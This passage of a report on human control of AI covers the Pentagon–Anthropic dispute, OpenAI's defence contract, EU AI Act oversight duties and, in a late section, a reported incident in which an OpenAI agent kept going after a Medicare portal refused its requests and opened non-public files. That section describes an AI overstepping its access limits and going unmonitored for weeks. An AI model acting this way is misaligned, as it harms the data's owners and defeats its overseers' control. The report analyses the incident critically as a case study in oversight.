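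The department's main argument was that Anthropic should not control military decisions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which he said belonged to the president and the American people. Fox News reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made the same point about "operational control". Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supported the department, made a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argued that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

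Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave more specific reasons in a memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, that it wanted terms stricter than the law, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also complained that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. In a later court declaration, he said Anthropic had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call it for permission to make an exception to one of its red lines.

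The department had reason to worry about that last arrangement, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to respond. But the two restrictions were ordinary contract terms, fixed before any operation, and Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier. He also confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to the use that one of its executives had reportedly questioned. Ending the contract would have settled the disagreement about terms, but the government went much further.

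#### The "supply chain risk" designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for a transition. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and said that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March he made formal determinations under two laws that let the department exclude suppliers from sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged the determinations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

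| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law under review | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does a "supply chain risk" require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

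The California court found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department had installed it, and could not see how the department used it. The court also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, two days after his memorandum, saying "we are very close here" on a contract. The ruling did not require the department to keep buying Claude.

In Washington, the majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions. Law firm Steptoe's note *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says they relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused researchers' questions at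 one agency. The California court had considered the same kind of evidence and noted that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the commercial model, not the version built for government. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

The two courts' views of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot change a model that the department has already installed, but it trains the next one and could build a refusal into it. The department tests each new model before using it, which reduces the danger but may not reveal every refusal.

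The courts differed more on what had caused the designation. In its order of 8 April, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the appeals court traced it to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. The California court concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. The refusal started the dispute, but it does not explain why the government also tried to bar military contractors from unrelated business with the company.

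On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The parties had not settled by then.

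On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because, he said, its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions in the court record. He may have been referring to the company's general usage policy, which does prohibit designing weapons.

Neither court had to decide whether a language model should direct a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that the department was not publicly known to be using a language model in an autonomous weapon.

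### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. It published part of the text the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under the agreement, the department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the models will not direct autonomous weapons on their own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

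The second sentence applies only where a law or policy already requires the department to provide human control, so it adds no limit of its own. Anthropic's restriction did not depend on government policy in this way.

| What law and policy require | Anthropic's restriction | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over every attack | Prohibits fully autonomous use | Prohibits it, as the rules already do |
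| Human control only in cities | Prohibits it everywhere | Prohibits it in cities, as the rules already do |
| No human control | Prohibits it everywhere | Prohibits nothing |

The US position is close to the last row. The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service explains does not mean manual control or a human in the loop. A person can assess the surroundings and launch a weapon that then operates by itself. The US delegation in Geneva also denied that existing law separately requires human control. It is therefore hard to find a case where the clause would apply on the government's own reading.

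OpenAI anticipated the worry that the government might loosen its rules. It said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not matter. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, reject this reading. They argue that "lawful" normally means lawful when somebody acts. They point out that in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that a clause requiring savings banks to follow applicable rules did not freeze those rules at signing. They also find no wording that would bring the directive into the contract as a lasting obligation.

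They worked only from the published text, and the full contract may contain more. But even if OpenAI is right about freezing, the contract would only preserve the January 2023 directive, which already permits autonomous weapons after rigorous testing.

OpenAI's better protection is technical. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, and involves staff with security clearance. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. Cloud-only supply rules out use in a munition with no radio link, but a munition with a link could in principle receive its targets from a distant server. OpenAI would then depend on its software to detect and refuse such use. The arrangement is awkward for the department's case against Anthropic, because the department accepted OpenAI's power to block uses after calling the same power a security risk with Anthropic.

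On 2 March the parties set a firmer limit on surveillance by adding a sentence stating that the department understood the contract to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans. OpenAI announced no similar addition on weapons.

Neither company's terms would do much to restrict AI-generated target lists. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so his restriction doesn't cover a system whose proposals an officer approves in 20 seconds. OpenAI's contract also covers other high-stakes decisions, but again only where existing rules require a person's approval, and it sets no standard for how carefully that person must review them.

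## How do rules for civilian AI use these concepts?

Civilians such as caseworkers and recruiters, who accept or reject what software proposes about other people, have a role similar to that of an officer who approves a target list. Since 2019 governments have adopted several texts about this civilian role, and most call it human oversight instead of human control. Part of their wording demonstrably comes from the weapons debate, while the rest is only similar to the wording used there.

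### How the words moved

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under it, those who build and run AI systems should provide safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) changed this to "capacity for human agency and oversight", and extended the safeguards to cover misuse and use outside a system's intended purpose. The principles are not binding, but 47 jurisdictions endorse them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

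"Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, whereas someone can oversee a system by watching it and stepping in when something looks wrong. The revised text therefore covers more risks but arguably calls for less human involvement in each decision. Neither version mentions weapons, so the only link to the Geneva debate is a resemblance.

The European wording has a documented connection to the weapons debate. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the European Commission, adopted "meaningful human control" as a principle for autonomous systems in general. The group acknowledged in its statement that the principle began as a proposal for limiting weapons. A second expert group built on that statement in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019), which put "human agency and oversight" first among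 seven requirements. The second group also discussed lethal autonomous weapons as a critical concern in the guidelines and backed a European Parliament resolution on them, so it clearly knew the weapons debate.

The terms changed meaning in civilian use. In the guidelines, a person is "on the loop" if they can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in use. That is weaker than the military sense, in which the supervisor can stop the attack. The ICRC was concerned with the agency of the person who attacks, but the guidelines mainly cover the agency of users, who should be able to make their own informed choices about AI. A caseworker can have full agency while the claimant has none, so civilian rules also need explanations and appeals.

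UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, came closest to the argument about delegating killing to machines. Its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI states that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", though the sentence does not mention weapons. UNESCO also asks states to ensure that responsibility can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity. This is easier to satisfy than a requirement to find a guilty individual, because a company can be responsible even if all its employees were careful.

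The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join it must adopt oversight requirements suited to the context and the risk, and make remedies available for violations of human rights. The convention is binding but largely lets states decide what oversight consists of. It does not cover national defence.

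The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns oversight into detailed legal duties. Its preamble repeats the expert group's seven requirements, so a chain of documents links a campaign phrase of 2013 to European law. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it does not use the word "meaningful" or require that oversight make a decision somebody's own act.

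### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including some used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Suppose a city council buys software that recommends which benefit claims to refuse. The company that developed it is the *provider*, the council is the *deployer*, and a caseworker oversees the software.

The provider has to design the software, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, for example caseworkers who treat a risk score as a final decision. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the software's autonomy and the context in which it is used. The provider can build them in where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the council to carry out, or do both. For example,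 it could make the software hold back each refusal until someone has opened the file, or tell the council to check every refusal.

The provider must deliver the software in a form that enables the caseworker, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

1. understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
2. remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
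3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The fourth and fifth abilities in the European Commission's *Article 14* show how much the setting matters. If the caseworker discovers next week that the software confused two claimants, the council can reverse the refusal and pay the arrears. Nobody can reverse a strike, so a rule for weapons has to rely much more on safeguards that apply before the decision takes effect.

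The second ability makes automation bias a legal concern, but the caseworker only has to be able to stay *aware* of the bias, and awareness may not reduce it much. Making people answer before they see the software's suggestion, as in the experiment on meal advice, would probably reduce it more. A provider could meet the narrow wording with a warning on the screen, but it would be hard to call the oversight effective if caseworkers still approved everything.

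It is still unclear how an authority would check this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. For the benefits software, an authority could use a checklist to confirm that a warning and an override button exist. In an empirical test, it could insert wrong recommendations into a caseworker's files and count how many she catches, and how many correct ones she overrules. Without a test of this kind, Article 14 could produce the false confidence that Green feared from oversight rules.

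#### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches in a day, and each officer recognises 80 per cent of them as false. One officer leaves 20 innocent people at risk. Two officers who judge independently, and who must both confirm a match, leave only four. If the second officer simply accepts whatever the first confirmed, there are still 20. The extra check also has a price. If each officer confirms 95 per cent of the real matches, two together confirm only about 90 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

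IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* presents the two-person rule as a general requirement for decisions that use biometric identification. But the rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception may remove the safeguard where people need it most, because police and border forces are among the most likely users of such software and a false match can lead them to detain someone.

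#### The deployer, the delay and the military exclusion

Article 26 also requires the council to follow the provider's instructions and to give the oversight task to people with competence, training, authority and support. The council must monitor the software and, if it may pose a serious risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must normally keep the software's logs for at least six months. It must also tell claimants that it uses such software in decisions about them. Requiring authority is useful because someone who can legally reject a recommendation may still fear her manager's reaction if she does so too often.

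None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as the benefits software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, nobody can use enforcement experience to show that Article 14 works.

Article 2(3) excludes systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its technology, so a face-recognition program falls under the Act when a civilian police force uses it, but a version that serves only an army does not. The Act's preamble states that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This is a documented link to the weapons debate, but it leaves the subject to bodies like the GGE. Because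 the GGE works only on autonomous weapons, software that proposes targets for an officer to approve falls outside both the Act and the GGE's work, although IHL still governs the attacks.

### Where the concepts match

The table pairs the ideas from the weapons debate with their nearest civilian equivalents, mainly in the AI Act.

| Weapons debate | Civilian equivalent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
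| Control over a weapon's effects | Human oversight of a system | Oversight relies partly on correcting decisions later, which is impossible after a lethal strike |
| Judgement about an attack | Review of individual decisions | Article 14 lets people override an output but generally does not make them review each one; the biometric check is an exception |
| Responsibility of states and commanders | Duties of providers and deployers | Civilian rules assign many duties to companies before anything goes wrong |
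| Accountability for an unlawful attack | Incident reports, complaints, explanations and fines | Affected people can start some of these procedures themselves |
| Agency of the person who uses force | Agency of users and people affected | The same word protects a different person |

The civilian rules also focus more on the conditions for using a system than on which systems to ban. Many states in Geneva want to decide which weapons to prohibit. The AI Act prohibits a few practices but permits a high-risk system if the provider and the deployer meet the conditions. It therefore treats a lack of human oversight as a defect that the provider must fix, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons regard a lack of human control as a reason to ban the weapon.

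Civilian law is stricter on design. According to Human Rights Watch, the reference to design and development was removed from the GGE's elements in September 2026. Article 14 of the EU AI Act begins with design, because a caseworker cannot add an override button to software built without one. An EU regulator can also act before anyone is harmed, and breaches of many of these duties carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

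The largest difference is probably in remedies. Under the AI Act, a claimant who loses her benefits can complain to an authority and, for many high-risk uses, ask the deployer to explain the system's part in the decision. EU data protection law also entitles people to human intervention in some decisions that software makes alone. International law gives the family of a patient killed in the ambulance strike no comparable remedy.

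### An agent in the Medicare portal

An AI agent fits this scheme less well than benefits software does, because it takes many steps by itself and may affect people who have never heard of it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI told Information Age the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

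The dates up to 19 September in the table below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament. Some reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent opened the files |
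| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff found the email |
| About 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |
| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public |
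| 6 October | 109 | An OpenAI executive apologised to a parliamentary inquiry |

#### Who could have intervened?

OpenAI had the best chance of stopping the agent, because it was running the agent internally, without the safeguards typical of its public models. But nobody seems to have been watching closely enough. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unintended ways. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said this had allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. If that is right, a stop function alone would not have been enough in June, because someone also had to learn that there was a reason to use it.

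Services Australia could have cut off the agent's access, but its own systems did not detect the breach. Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The portal had refused some of the agent's requests. The agent should have treated those refusals as a human decision, since somebody had chosen not to make the files public. Instead, it pursued the immediate reason for its task, which was to answer a question about spending, and ignored a more important reason to stop. In the Delft philosophers' terms, it failed the tracking condition. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met, because OpenAI's engineers may have understood that agents can misbehave in general but been unable to foresee this case.

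#### Who knew, and who answered?

Nobody appears to have known about the breach for nearly eight weeks. OpenAI then found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and for about four more weeks only OpenAI knew. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The government had still not heard about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

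Kwon said the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts and because its staff treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts. He said neither reason was good enough. The government was slow too. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline for companies would not have solved the government's delay.

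OpenAI answered for the incident by explaining it and apologising. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* notes that Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon instead. There were few formal consequences. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an unsigned blog post that cites the Guardian, says OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

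The case fits poorly with the AI Act's division of duties between providers and deployers. OpenAI was in effect both, while the agency affected was neither and had no say in the test. European law might not have helped much even if the portal had been in Europe. Research on medical spending is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably not have applied. An agent with access to the live internet can affect outsiders long before it reaches the market, but the Act exempts most research and testing at that stage, other than testing in real-world conditions.

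#### Australia's response

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny is only that the government "consider" such reporting. He announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and promised legislation for 2027. The full review remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether its findings support the recommendations.

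One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that a company could be guilty if a model it developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The proposal resembles command responsibility but avoids the obstacle that a machine cannot commit a crime, because the model's conduct would only have to be harmful, not criminal. Nobody would have to prove what the model intended or that an executive knew about the conduct.

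The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun is a figure of speech and doesn't show that the proposal came from the weapons debate. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, is a more direct connection to that debate. According to Bot Mutiny, he wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. Personal liability would frighten executives more than fines, but a court would need to find an individual at fault, and the responsibility gap could reappear.

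### Applying meaningful human control to agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and favours agents over which people keep some control. This position is the closest civilian counterpart to a ban on autonomous weapons, but it is difficult to enforce because the same model can work under close supervision or alone.

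*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, proposes a more flexible scheme with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only monitor the agent and stop it in an emergency. The scheme is useful to a company choosing how an agent should work, but its labels have the same weakness as the military loops. In June, the Medicare agent apparently did not even have an effective observer.

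The Medicare case fits the warning about proximal and distal reasons in the 2026 paper on anticipatory oversight of agents. In response to the breach, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete their tasks. If an evaluation had scored only the answer on medical spending, the agent might have received full marks.

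The measures for autonomous weapons suggest further limits. A company could restrict an agent to certain websites for a certain time, much as a commander restricts where and for how long a munition can operate. It could also require the agent to stop when a website blocks it, and to ask a person before trying anything else. These limits would have suited the Medicare task, which was not urgent. However, they would make agents slower, and people who receive hundreds of requests a day may approve them out of habit.

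People also cannot review everything agents do. Spending 20 seconds on each of a billion runs would take about 5.6 million hours, or roughly 2,800 working years. Software has to select the runs that people see, so human control depends on the software's alarms. A false alarm rate of one in a million runs would still produce 1,000 false alarms per billion runs. Real-time alarms of the kind OpenAI described are therefore necessary, but a regulator would also need to know how many incidents they miss, how quickly a person responds, and whether that person may stop a training run without asking permission.
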